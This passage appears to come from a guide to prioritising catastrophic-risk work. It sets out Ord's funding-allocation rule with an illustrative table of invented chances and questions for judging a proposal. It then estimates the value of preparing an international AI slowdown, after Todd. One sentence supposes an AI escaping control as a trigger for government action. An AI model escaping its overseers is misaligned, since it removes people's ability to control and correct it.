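Suppose an extra million dollars could remove 0.15 points of risk through general repair, 0.20 through alignment research and 0.30 through AI agreements, if each worked in time. The agreement figure assumes a 3 percent cut in AI risk. If returns diminish as they do under Ord's rule, a donor starting from nothing should multiply each figure by the chance that the work comes in time, then divide the money in proportion to the results. The table assumes that advanced AI settles the other risks for better or worse, so general repair helps only if it comes first.

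| Advanced AI arrives in | General repair | AI agreements | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5% chance of being in time: 3% of the money | 30% chance: 38% | 70% chance: 59% |
| 10 years | 30% chance: 11% | 60% chance: 44% | 90% chance: 44% |
| 25 years | 70% chance: 19% | 80% chance: 44% | 100% chance: 37% |

The chances are invented, but general repair gains most from a longer timeline whenever it is the slowest of the three. A donor who is unsure about the date can average over the possible ones. With a 50 percent chance of three years, 30 percent of ten and 20 percent of 25, the best split of the money is 11 percent for general repair, 42 percent for agreements and 47 percent for alignment research.

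These shares describe how the world should divide its money if nobody were spending any yet. Real donors add to what others already spend, and Ord thinks they should try to move the total towards the best division. Since broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more, a small donor might reasonably give it nothing, even with a 25-year timeline. An exception would be a reform that existing budgets neglect and that has an unusually clear connection to catastrophic risk.

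A single person has even less reason to copy the table. Ord thinks individuals and small groups usually do best by focusing on one risk. Someone with 15 years' experience in diplomacy may achieve more by working on inspections than by retraining as an alignment researcher. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks whether some risks are so much more important than others that retraining would still be worthwhile. The answer depends partly on how long retraining takes, since three years of it would use up a three-year timeline.

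### Questions for judging a proposal

Someone with a particular proposal could begin with five questions:

1. Which risks would it reduce, and by what proportion?
2. How likely is it to work before advanced AI arrives?
3. What would one more person or dollar add to what others are already doing?
4. How could it make things worse?
5. What could the same people achieve by doing alignment research?

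One of Todd's priorities is to prepare for an international slowdown. He doesn't expect governments to agree to one right now, but thinks an event such as an AI escaping could change their minds. Meanwhile, people could work out how a slowdown would operate, design ways to check that countries comply, and build contacts between Chinese and Western researchers.

Buying time would mainly reduce AI risk. Todd thinks even one extra year could help significantly if it came when AI was starting to speed up its own development. That period might otherwise take three to twelve months, and he would prefer to spread it over ten years.

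A plan could be ready within a year or two, but it would be useless unless governments wanted it before AI became too advanced. Detailed proposals already exist, including Scher and colleagues' draft agreement and the AI Futures Project's scenario, so another would add little. Testing whether inspectors can find hidden training runs would probably add more.

A poor plan could concentrate power or slow only the developers who obeyed it, especially if frightened governments adopted it in a hurry. The team would need to look for such faults before a crisis.

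To compare the proposal with alignment research, suppose 20 people work on it for two years, giving up 40 researcher-years of alignment work. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that governments will want a slowdown in time and, if they do, a 5 percent chance that it will happen only because of the team's preparation. The team then has a 1 percent chance of causing a slowdown. If 3,000 alignment researchers would benefit, each year of slowdown has an expected value of 30 researcher-years, so the proposal breaks even if the slowdown lasts 16 months. A ten-year slowdown would have an expected value of 300 researcher-years.

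The 5 percent figure is the least reliable. If it were 1 percent, the slowdown would have to last almost seven years to break even. Nobody can measure the figure in advance, but within a few months the team could find out whether officials in Washington and Beijing were willing to discuss the plan. If they weren't, most of the 20 people could return to alignment research with more than a year and a half of the two years left.
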